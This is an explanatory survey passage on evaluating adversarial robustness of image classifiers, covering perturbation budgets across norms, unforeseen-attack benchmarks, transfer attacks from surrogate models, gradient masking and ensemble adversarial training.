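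Measured curves can also save computation. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve at 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve at 12,000, it will stay below it. In one such comparison, Scionis and colleagues could reject the new model after a third of the usual computation. However, the established model's curve is only an upper bound, and an attack outside their set might lower it. They used only white-box, gradient-based attacks, and they warn that these don't faithfully evaluate defenses that hide their gradients, which could look robust along much of their curves.

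### Claims that end at a stated budget

A claim of robustness up to 8/255 doesn't cover perturbations of 16/255. Carlini and colleagues' guidelines therefore don't count success outside the stated limits as a break of the defense. To refute a defense against ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, for example, an attack has to succeed with changes below 1.5. So the MNIST network's 15% at 0.4 doesn't refute the claim that it is robust at 0.3. Dong and colleagues likewise noted that their tests outside a defense's intended threat model weren't meant to contradict earlier results.

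One reply is that the budget itself needs justification. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to justify any limit on the attacker and, if the purpose is security, to describe an attacker who could really exist. Someone who uploads an altered picture to evade a filter has no reason to stop at 8/255 if 12/255 works and looks almost the same. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) makes a similar argument. It cites an earlier experiment in which models proven robust at small budgets were fooled by changes that were large as measured by the norm but altered the picture's meaning very little.

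Only adversarial examples within 8/255 can disprove a claim that a model is robust at 8/255. But people often take a high score to mean, more broadly, that the model now relies on features that small changes can't disturb. That conclusion isn't justified for a network that loses 76 points when the budget rises from 0.3 to 0.4, even if every figure its designers published is correct.

### Changes that alter the correct label

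The second objection is that a large enough change can make an image show something else. The model should then change its answer, but robust accuracy counts the new answer as an error. Mądry and colleagues published MNIST examples, with ℓ2 changes of up to 4, that they expected people to misclassify too.

Kim and colleagues show how a larger budget creates a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose two pictures with different labels are a distance *D* apart, and a model classifies both correctly. The picture halfway between them is *D*/2 from each, and the label the model gives it can match at most one of them, so the model can't be robust on both at any budget of *D*/2 or more. Once the budget reaches *D*, each picture counts as an adversarial example for the other, and a model that resists the attack on one must misclassify the other. Carlini and colleagues use similar reasoning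 to set a limit for MNIST. The median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest picture with another label is less than 9, so a median robustness above 9 isn't feasible.

High scores at large budgets can be misleading for the same reason. Shaeiri and colleagues' network kept 90% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.4, so it usually gave the original label after PGD had altered the picture. But a person might not give the original label to every picture within that budget. An invariance attack exploits this difference by changing the picture until people would label it differently while the model's answer stays the same. Ordinary robust accuracy counts that answer as correct, although it is now wrong. Kim and colleagues warn that choosing models by their robust accuracy at a large ε can favor such excessive invariance.

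One remedy is oracle-invariant evaluation, which counts only perturbations that an oracle judges to leave the correct label unchanged. In principle the oracle is a person, but people can't check every step of an attack, so evaluators need a substitute. Kim and colleagues object that if the substitute is another model, the meaning of robustness depends on which model the evaluator picks.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule that needs no oracle. The attacker may change a picture by up to ε, but only to points that are closer to the original than to any other picture in the dataset. The permitted regions never overlap, so a model can be accurate and robust at any budget. They proved that, with no limit on ε, the most robust classifier on the training data gives each input the label of the nearest training picture. This result is also a reason to doubt the rule, since nearest neighbors in pixel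 values are a poor guide to what a new photograph shows, and the proof doesn't address generalization. The rule prevents contradictions between labeled pictures, but it doesn't ensure that a person would see the same object throughout each region.

The objection is weaker near the training budget. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier argument that commonly used budgets are small enough to avoid the conflict. A test at 1.5 or 2 times such a budget can therefore still measure how quickly useful robustness fades, provided someone looks at the altered images. At much larger budgets, the correct label often changes too, so a high score is a reason to distrust the attack or the model.

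### Training at a slightly larger budget

Training with a larger budget than the test uses can slightly improve the test score. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 models with budgets 10% and 20% larger than the 8/255 used in the test. They tested with a combination of strong attacks, including parts of AutoAttack. They also trained some models on 500,000 additional images.

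| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Ordinary, 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| Ordinary, 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |

Without the extra images, the larger budgets raised robust accuracy by about one point, matching TRADES. This gain is several times the variation between runs of the ordinary method, which is about 0.2 points. With the extra images, the gain was only about a third of a point, close to that variation. The comparison also slightly favors the larger budgets, because the first row summarizes ten runs and the other rows report the better of two. Gowal and colleagues had expected a larger budget to trade clean accuracy for robustness. They saw no similar gain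 for TRADES, possibly because its loss already controls that trade-off.

On CIFAR-10, much larger increases in the training budget lower clean accuracy more. Shaeiri and colleagues' model trained at 16/255 scored 56% at 8/255, three points above the model trained at 8/255, but its clean accuracy was 75% instead of 87%. The model trained at 32/255 scored only 33% on clean images and 28% at 8/255. On MNIST, training at 0.4 raised accuracy at 0.3 from 91% to 94% and left clean accuracy at 98%. A model trained at a larger budget than the models it is compared with also has an advantage in any test beyond 8/255, so a fair comparison at those budgets has to include each model's training budget.

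## Attacking with other kinds of distortion

A larger ℓ∞ budget still limits how much each pixel value can change. An attacker can drop that limit and change a few pixels completely, warp the picture, or cover it with artificial snow. Such an attack may still use PGD, but it searches a different set of changes. If an ℓ1 attack fools a model trained against ℓ∞ changes, the model's ℓ∞ score may still be correct, because the successful changes usually lie outside the ℓ∞ budget. A new algorithm has to fool the model within that budget to show that the score was too high. Successful attacks outside the budget, including those that use a larger ℓ∞ budget, show how little the training covered.

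### The shapes of the budgets

For an input with two values, an ℓ∞ budget allows changes within a square, an ℓ2 budget within a circle, and an ℓ1 budget within a diamond. At equal ε, the diamond lies inside the circle, which lies inside the square. Researchers therefore give ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks larger values of ε, so that the diamond's corners extend beyond the sides of the square.

The differences grow with the number of values. *S2O* (2026), which proposes a training method, tests CIFAR-10 models at budgets including the three below. A step is 1/255 of the pixel range.

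| Budget | Spread evenly over all 3,072 values | Concentrated on a few values |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 steps each | 8 steps each |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | About 7 steps each | 2 values across the full range |
| ℓ1, 12 | About 1 step each | 12 values across the full range |

Moving every value by eight steps gives an ℓ1 norm of 96, which is eight times the ℓ1 budget. Moving one value from 0 to 255 uses a twelfth of the ℓ1 budget but is 32 times the ℓ∞ budget.

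A linear model with weights *w*ᵢ shows why robustness to one norm may not carry over to another. The largest shift an attacker can cause in its output is

$$\varepsilon_\infty \sum_i |w_i| \;\text{ under } \ell_\infty, \qquad \varepsilon_2 \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} \;\text{ under } \ell_2, \qquad \varepsilon_1 \max_i |w_i| \;\text{ under } \ell_1.$$

A model that puts large weights on a few inputs can keep the first quantity small, but the last one is then large. A model that puts small weights on many inputs has the opposite problem.

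### The MNIST network under other norms

Mądry and colleagues released their MNIST network for a public competition that limited attackers to ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit. Their elastic-net attack (EAD) minimizes

$$c\, f(x') + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_1 + \|x'-x\|_2^2$$

where *f* falls as the attack succeeds and *c* and β set the weights of the terms. The ℓ1 term favors changes to few pixels. A confidence setting, κ, controls how far the wrong class must lead before *f* stops falling. Sharma and Chen made the examples on three undefended networks and ran them against the adversarially trained one, using 1,000 test digits. The distortions below are averages over successful examples.

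| Attack | Success rate | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |

The first two attacks have the same average ℓ∞ distortion, but PGD's ℓ1 distortion is 14 times larger and its pictures look much noisier. Sharma and Chen concluded from looking at examples, without a study of human viewers, that the ℓ∞ norm alone is a poor measure of visible change. The 94.5% success rate also required an average ℓ2 change of 4.2, slightly more than the changes Mądry and colleagues had expected to mislead people too.

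Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, looked for the smallest input changes that would make the same network misclassify digits. They ran many attacks under each norm and kept the smallest successful change they found for each digit. The numbers in brackets are the median sizes of these changes.

| Norm and budget | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
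|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0% (0.08) | 88% (0.34) |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 8% (1.1) | 35% (1.4) |
| ℓ0, 12 pixels | 19% (9 pixels) | 0% (4 pixels) |

Adversarial training made the network much more robust under ℓ∞, slightly more robust under ℓ2 and less robust under ℓ0. The ℓ0 result came from a gradient-free attack that adds black and white specks until the predicted label changes, then restores as many pixels as it can while keeping the image misclassified.

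The ℓ2 result also depended on a gradient-free method. The Boundary Attack reduced the model's accuracy to 37%, while an ℓ2 version of the basic iterative method reduced it only to 88%. Without the Boundary Attack, Schott and colleagues would have recorded substantial ℓ2 robustness. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median ℓ2 distance above 5.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) attacked an MNIST model that they had trained against ℓ∞ changes. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, PGD left 78.1% accuracy, while the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 14.0%. They traced the discrepancy to the network's threshold filters. Unlike an ℓ∞ attack within the budget, an ℓ2 attack can push a black pixel past the threshold, but the gradient is zero until the pixel gets there, so PGD has no information about which pixels to raise. A model can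 therefore have reliable gradients under the norm it was trained on and masked gradients under another, so a high score under a new norm should also be checked with a gradient-free attack.

Schott and colleagues also found that thresholds alone provide much of the ℓ∞ robustness. They trained an ordinary network on digits with every pixel rounded to black or white, and rounded the test digits the same way. The network kept 64% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 but only 3% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.

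### A trade-off between perturbation types

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple classification task, one model cannot resist several kinds of change to its input. The label *y* is +1 or −1. The input has one strong feature, *x*₀, which equals *y* with probability *p*₀ and −*y* otherwise. It also has *d* weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean *y*η and variance 1, where η = α/√*d* for some constant α.

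With *p*₀ = 0.95, α = 2 and 10,000 weak features, η is 0.02. The strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of the sum of all 10,000 is right 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ change of 2η, or 0.04, can make the weak features together look like the other class, but it can't flip the strong feature. An ℓ1 change of 2 can flip the strong feature, but it moves the sum of the weak ones by at most 2, which is small compared with that sum's standard deviation of 100.

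The theorem states that, for every classifier,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(\ell_\infty,\, 2\eta) + \mathrm{Acc}(\ell_1,\, 2)\big] \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where Acc is accuracy under the strongest attack within the budget. To see why, start with an input labeled +1 and apply the ℓ∞ change. Its strong feature still points to +1, while its weak features point to −1. Now start with an input labeled −1 and flip its strong feature. The result has exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell the two cases apart, and any accuracy it gains on one it loses on the other. A classifier that always answers +1 does just as well.

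The proof assumes that each attack can completely destroy one kind of evidence and that no other evidence survives both attacks, which may not be true of photographs. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data, and that a nonlinear classifier can resist both attacks under other settings of the same task.

They found a milder trade-off in their experiments. They trained CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an ℓ1 budget of 2,000/255 (about 7.8), or both. The "average" strategy trains on both adversarial versions of each picture, while the "max" strategy trains only on the one with the higher loss. The last column is union accuracy, the share of pictures on which every attack of both types fails.

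| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, max | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If there were no trade-off, one model could match the best specialist under each norm and reach a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. The max strategy came within about five points of that and lost less than one point of clean accuracy compared with ℓ∞ training. The remaining gap may not be inevitable, because both jointly trained models fitted the training pictures perfectly and lacked robustness only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the models may have memorized more because they failed to find features that resist both attacks.

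Training jointly on three norms worked less well on MNIST. Models trained on a single norm scored 91.1% under ℓ∞, 78.5% under ℓ1 and 71.8% under ℓ2, but the best joint model had a union accuracy of only 52.4%. It had again learned threshold filters, which resisted ℓ∞ changes and masked the gradients used by the ℓ1 and ℓ2 training attacks. PGD training can therefore also cause gradient masking, even though it uses a multi-step attack.

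An attacker can also combine distortions, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel noise. Tramèr and Boneh tested these combinations on models trained with the max strategy. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. This small drop is consistent with their proof that, for linear classifiers, mixing two ℓp attacks is no stronger than using the better one on each input.

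### Thirty-two attacks on ImageNet

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, measured how far robustness carries over on full-size photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They used five types of attack at six or seven sizes each, 32 in all, and trained a 50-layer network against each one. Three types were ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes. The fourth altered the frequency components that JPEG compression uses to store a picture. The fifth, elastic deformation, computes

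$$x'(i,j) = x\big((i,j) + V(i,j)\big)$$

so that each pixel takes its color from a nearby point. The attack chooses the displacements *V*, which it smooths so that neighboring pixels move together.

Training against elastic attacks of size 4 or more generally raised accuracy against large elastic attacks and lowered it against all other types of attack. Compared with ℓ∞ training, ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy against all the others. Kang and colleagues were not confident that even 100 steps were enough to solve the elastic attack's optimization problem, so the networks may be less robust to elastic attacks than measured, but this doesn't affect the measured drop in accuracy against the other types.

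### Choosing comparable budgets

Comparisons between distortion types can go wrong if one attack's budget is more generous than another's, and there is no natural way to equate a change of eight pixel steps with a displacement of four. In their study of the 32 attacks, Kang and colleagues recommend a range of sizes for each type. At the smallest size, a model trained against the attack should be about as accurate under it as an ordinary model is on clean pictures. At the largest, the attack should either confuse people or greatly reduce the accuracy even of a model trained against it. When the researchers deliberately chose mismatched ranges, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than in the full results.

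Even with suitable ranges, the sizes of two attacks may not grow at the same rate, so Kang and colleagues drew only conclusions that held across many sizes. For example, elastic training lowered accuracy against every other type of attack at every size. Testing at a single size can miss a weakness. In a later experiment, an ℓ2-trained model appeared to resist elastic attacks at small sizes but failed at large ones.

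In Schott and colleagues' tests, the choice of perturbation size also determined which model ranked higher under a single norm. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, outscored another model by 88% to 77% at that budget. The other model had the larger median distance, 0.44 against 0.34, and would have scored much higher than Mądry and colleagues' network at 0.35. Medians don't depend on a chosen size, but a median of 1.4 under ℓ2 still can't be compared directly with one of 0.34 under ℓ∞.

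Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, handled this by comparing each model with specialists. For attack *A* at size ε, let ATA(*A*, ε) be the best accuracy that any model of a fixed design reaches after adversarial training against *A*. The score for one attack is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

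If a model's accuracies at the six sizes add up to 240 points and the specialists' add up to 400, the model scores 60. The six sizes are those at which the specialists' accuracies come closest to the corresponding figures for ℓ∞. This makes attacks comparable in how hard they are to train against, but not necessarily in how visible they are. The scale also depends on current training methods, because a better specialist would lower every other model's score.

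Training budgets also need to be matched, because a larger budget usually lowers clean accuracy. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, adjusted each method's budget until all the models had similar clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the resulting budgets were 10/255 for ℓ∞ training and 1.3 for ℓ2. Their own training attack replaces the fixed budget with a penalty proportional to the ℓ2 size of the change. On attacks not used in training, models trained with it had an average accuracy 5.9 points higher than those trained with comparable methods on CIFAR-10, and 3.2 points higher on 100 ImageNet classes.

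### Benchmarks for unforeseen attacks

Kang and colleagues built the UAR score into a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, whose attacks designers are asked not to train against. It averages the score over six attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, and optimized versions of fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. These are some of the results for 100 ImageNet classes, with ℓ∞ sizes in pixel steps:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Average score on the six attacks |
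|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training helped considerably against distortions that were not used in training. But as the ℓ∞ budget increased from 4 to 16, the ℓ∞ score rose by 17 points while the average on the other attacks fell by about five. An evaluator who ran only ℓ∞ attacks would have seen steady improvement. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together reached 50.9, barely above ℓ2 training alone, and took twice the computation.

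In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues added many more attacks and chose eight for the main test. They replaced UAR with plain accuracy averaged over the eight attacks, each at one medium size, and used a human study to check that the distorted images remained recognizable. An ordinary 50-layer network averaged 1.6%. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 raised this to 10.0%, and an ℓ2 budget of 5 raised it to 13.9%, with similar clean accuracy.

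ℓ2 training doesn't always have an advantage over ℓ∞ training. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues measured 45.8% for ℓ2 and 41.5% for ℓ∞, but with 50 million generated training images and smaller budgets, the figures were 51.2% for ℓ2 and 51.5% for ℓ∞.

Some networks without adversarial training also did well. One large modern network averaged 19.2% accuracy on the eight attacks but scored 0.0% under ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. The small network adversarially trained at 8/255 averaged 10.0% and scored 38.9% under the same ℓ∞ attack. The two networks differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. It does show that ℓ∞ accuracy is not a substitute for measuring accuracy on the other distortions. Combining adversarial training with the data augmentation method PixMix raised the CIFAR-10 average from 41.4% to 47.4% and also raised clean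 accuracy.

Accuracy averages 10.0% across the eight attacks, but it is 23.9% against one that overlays wood-like rings and only 0.7% against one that overlays colored polygons. An attacker who could choose any of the eight would therefore reduce accuracy to 0.7% or less.

### Recent results across several norms

Union accuracy lets the attacker choose the norm for each input, and recent papers report it for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together. *Auto-ART* tested ten RobustBench models and found that worst-case accuracy across several norms averaged 23.5 points lower than accuracy under ℓ∞ alone. For models trained against ℓ∞ changes, ℓ1 attacks consistently lowered accuracy the most, as they had in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiment seven years earlier.

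Training on several norms still leaves accuracy low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which routes each image among several specialized networks, reached a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two older methods. On 100 ImageNet classes, it reached 39.65%, compared with 37.52% and 35.84%.

Union scores are comparable only when all the budgets match. *S2O* reports results for two sets of budgets. Both use 12 for ℓ1, but one uses 2/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, while the other uses 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 1.5 for ℓ2. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1.

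Computation is another obstacle, because the cost of joint training grows with the number of attack types. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) reduces it by training on one type at a time. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes earlier work that trained only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, because robustness to both also gives some robustness to the norms between them. The linear model shows how much. The sum of its squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so a model that withstands ℓ1 changes of ε₁ and ℓ∞ changes of ε∞ also withstands ℓ2 changes of

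$$\varepsilon_2 = \sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}$$

With an ℓ1 budget of 12 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this gives an ℓ2 radius of about 0.61. That covers the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 but not the 1.5 in *S2O*'s second set. The calculation also assumes a linear model, and neural networks are only approximately linear.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries* assumes that designers can't list every attack in advance but can update a model when they learn of a new one. Another approach, purification, tries to remove the attacker's changes before classification. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that purification methods generalize better than adversarial training to norms not used in training, while adversarially trained models are more robust when the attack algorithm changes but the norm stays the same. Purification scores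 need particular caution because a stronger attack defeated PixelDefend, an early purification defense.

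## Attacks carried over from surrogate models

An evaluator can also keep the budget and the algorithm fixed and take the gradients from a different model. In a transfer attack, the evaluator makes adversarial examples on a surrogate model and runs them against the target. The attack uses no gradients from the target, so a distorted loss surface there can't misdirect it, which makes it a useful check for gradient masking. But its strength depends heavily on the surrogate. Under seven-step PGD at 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is 86% accurate on examples from one surrogate, 64% on examples from another, and 50% when PGD uses the network's own gradients.

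### Running the attack

The evaluator first chooses a surrogate, which can be the target without its defense, a second model trained the same way from different random weights, a public model with another design, or a model trained to imitate the target's outputs. The evaluator then attacks the surrogate with full access to its weights, under the norm and budget stated in the target's threat model.

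An example that barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may not cross the target's, because the two boundaries lie in slightly different places. Evaluators therefore continue the attack after the surrogate first gives a wrong label, to produce high-confidence examples that the surrogate misclassifies by a wide margin. In Sharma and Chen's transfer attack on the MNIST network, a higher confidence setting made far more examples succeed, but it also made the perturbations larger. PGD needs no such setting if it runs for all its steps, because it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed.

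The attack that works best on the surrogate isn't always the one that transfers best. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared transfer attacks on ImageNet pictures at 16/255, using an undefended 50-layer network as the surrogate. The surrogate misclassified 49.2% of its own FGSM examples and 99.6% of those from the basic iterative method. On VGG-16, an undefended network with a different design, the order was reversed, with error rates of 54.6% for FGSM and 36.5% for the iterative method. The iterative method apparently exploits details of the surrogate's loss surface that other networks don't share. A common remedy is momentum, which accumulates the gradients from successive steps:

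$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta_s, x^{t}, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta_s, x^{t}, y)\|_1}$$

Here θₛ are the surrogate's weights, and μ controls how much of the earlier gradients the attack retains. Each step follows the sign of *g* instead of the sign of the latest gradient. Momentum raised the error rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9% but barely changed it on the surrogate.

The last step is to compare the transfer attack with a white-box attack on each input, because the totals can look normal even when the white-box attack fails on inputs where the transfer attack succeeds. Suppose a white-box attack fools the target on 55 of 100 pictures and transferred examples fool it on 40, including eight on which the white-box attack failed. Together the two attacks fool the target on 63 pictures, so robust accuracy is at most 37%, instead of the 45% measured with the white-box attack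 alone.

Those eight pictures show that the white-box attack missed adversarial examples that someone with the target's weights could have found by training and attacking a surrogate.

PGD can stop at a local maximum, so it normally misses a few adversarial examples. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Uesato and colleagues found that a gradient-free attack succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Running PGD with more steps, more restarts or a margin loss may find the missed examples. If transferred examples succeed on many images where PGD fails, and especially if they lower overall accuracy further than a well-tuned white-box attack, gradient masking is the likely cause.

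### Why a failed transfer proves little

A target that resists transferred examples may still have no robustness. Uesato and colleagues point out that even a perfect attack on the surrogate might not fool the target, because the attack was optimized against a different model. A non-robust target's accuracy on transferred examples can be anywhere from zero to its clean accuracy, depending on how closely the surrogate resembles it.

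One defense that Uesato and colleagues tested, the high-level guided denoiser, uses a second network to clean each picture before it reaches an ordinary classifier. Its designers had tested it with adversarial examples made on the classifier alone. When Uesato and colleagues repeated this test on ImageNet at 2/255, the defense kept 75% accuracy. But the denoiser and classifier together form one differentiable network, and PGD through both reduced accuracy to 0%. The transferred examples had failed because the attack ignored the denoiser, even though the surrogate contained the target's entire classifier.

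One defense randomly resizes and pads each picture. Its designers built a surrogate from 21 fixed combinations of size and padding, and adversarial examples made on that surrogate reduced the defense's accuracy to 36%. An attack that sampled new random combinations as it ran reduced accuracy to about 1%.

The denoiser had won a 2017 competition on adversarial examples held by NIPS, a machine learning conference. Teams submitted attacks without access to the defenses, and each defense's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, who had also entered a model, the denoiser averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. A better transfer attack can expose the same weakness. In the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, the denoiser's error rate was 5.9% under the basic iterative method and 73.6% under GRA, a newer attack, with the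 same surrogate and budget.

The error rate of an adversarially trained model in that comparison rose only from 39.7% to 49.7%. Much of the 39.7% probably isn't due to the attack, because the error rate also counts pictures that the model would misclassify even without the attack. Adversarially trained ImageNet models often misclassify a third of clean pictures.

### One network, several surrogates

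Mądry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture on natural images, FGSM examples or PGD examples. They then used seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 to craft adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another that had been trained independently. Each row of the table below gives the accuracy of one target network.

| Target's training | Clean pictures | White-box PGD | From an ordinary copy | From an FGSM-trained copy | From a PGD-trained copy |
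|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 79.7% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 64.2% |

For each target, the most effective surrogate was a copy trained in the same way. Examples from an ordinarily trained copy reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to only 1.3 points below its clean accuracy, so an evaluator who used only that surrogate would have recorded robust accuracy of 86%. Examples from a PGD-trained copy reduced accuracy to 64.2%, still well above the white-box result. White-box PGD is expected to be stronger than a transfer attack when the network has useful gradients, but a weaker transfer attack doesn't rule out adversarial examples that both attacks missed.

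Transfer results also depend on the surrogate's design and the attack's loss. The same target kept 72.1% accuracy on examples from a narrower PGD-trained network. A 30-step margin attack reduced the target's accuracy to 46.8% when it used the target's own gradients, but left it at 78.7% when transferred from the PGD-trained copy.

The ordinary target's accuracy was lower under transfer (0.0%) than under the white-box attack (4.1%). This network had no defense that could have learned to mask its gradients, so the white-box attack was probably weak. For example, very confident predictions can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. A small advantage for transferred examples is therefore a reason to improve the white-box attack before concluding that the defense masks gradients.

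A surrogate trained like the target is a poor choice when that training has masked the gradients, as results for FGSM show. The FGSM-trained network scored 95.1% under white-box FGSM but only 53.7% on FGSM examples from an ordinarily trained copy, which reveals the masking. It scored 92.2% on examples from another FGSM-trained copy, higher than its accuracy on clean images, because that copy's gradients misled FGSM in the same way. An evaluator who doesn't yet know whether training has masked the gradients should use at least two surrogates, one trained ordinarily and one trained like the target. The first has gradients that adversarial training hasn't distorted, and the second is more likely to share the target's remaining weaknesses.

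### Ensemble adversarial training

Transfer attacks also changed how researchers interpreted single-step training on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues had found that multi-step attacks defeated their single-step-trained network but rarely transferred between models, so they concluded that the network would resist attackers who lacked its weights.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this conclusion in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They used a one-step attack toward the least likely class, with a budget of 16/256, on 10,000 images. The last column below gives the lowest accuracy on adversarial examples from any of four other networks.

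| Target | Clean pictures | White-box attack | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 56.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 78.0% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 62.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 80.2% | 78.6% | 69.0% |

The white-box attack was stronger than the transfer attack on both ordinary networks. On each adversarially trained network, however, transferred examples lowered accuracy almost ten points more than examples made with the network's own gradients, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

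The transfer attack revealed the problem but greatly understated it. When Tramèr and colleagues added a small random step before computing the gradient, the white-box attack reduced the adversarially trained Inception v3's accuracy to 35.2%. The 63.7% accuracy under the transfer attack was therefore still nearly 30 points too high as an estimate of robust accuracy.

Single-step training fails in this way because the weights being trained also determine the attack. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the adversarial examples from other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network in training can't change those weights, so it can't weaken these examples and has to learn to classify them. Half the pictures in each batch are adversarial, and their source alternates between the current network and two or three fixed ones. The method can also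 save computation, since the trainer can compute the fixed networks' gradients in advance.

The test used 20 attacks transferred from three networks that had played no part in training. The lowest accuracy under any of these attacks was 73.0% for an Inception ResNet v2 trained with examples from fixed networks, compared with 65.5% after ordinary single-step training. Clean accuracy was almost the same. For Inception v3, training with examples from three fixed networks raised the lowest accuracy from 59.2% to 66.6%.

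The accuracy of that Inception v3 under the white-box one-step attack fell from 73.4% to 56.7%, partly because the network had trained on fewer examples from that attack. But Tramèr and colleagues found that the one-step attack now came closer to the highest loss that a multi-step attack could reach, which suggests less masking. The networks were still not robust to white-box attacks, as multi-step attacks caused about as many errors as they had after ordinary single-step training.

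The defense was therefore mainly useful against attackers who lacked the model's weights, and at first it appeared to work well. The Inception ResNet v2 ranked first among 70 entries in the first round of the 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on a deliberately easy set of pictures. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a model robust to the transferred examples used in training has limited error under a future transfer attack, provided the new attack is not "much stronger" on average than the ones used in training.

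Later attacks became much stronger as researchers added momentum, transformed the picture before each gradient computation, or changed how gradients pass through the surrogate's skip connections, which carry a layer's input directly past it. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that the strongest of these attacks cut the accuracy of their best ImageNet model to 22% at 16/255, compared with 73.0% in the original tests at nearly the same budget. The model's weights hadn't changed, so the whole difference comes from better use of surrogates. They recommended multi-step adversarial training instead, even against attackers who don't have the weights.

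### Robust surrogates at a large budget

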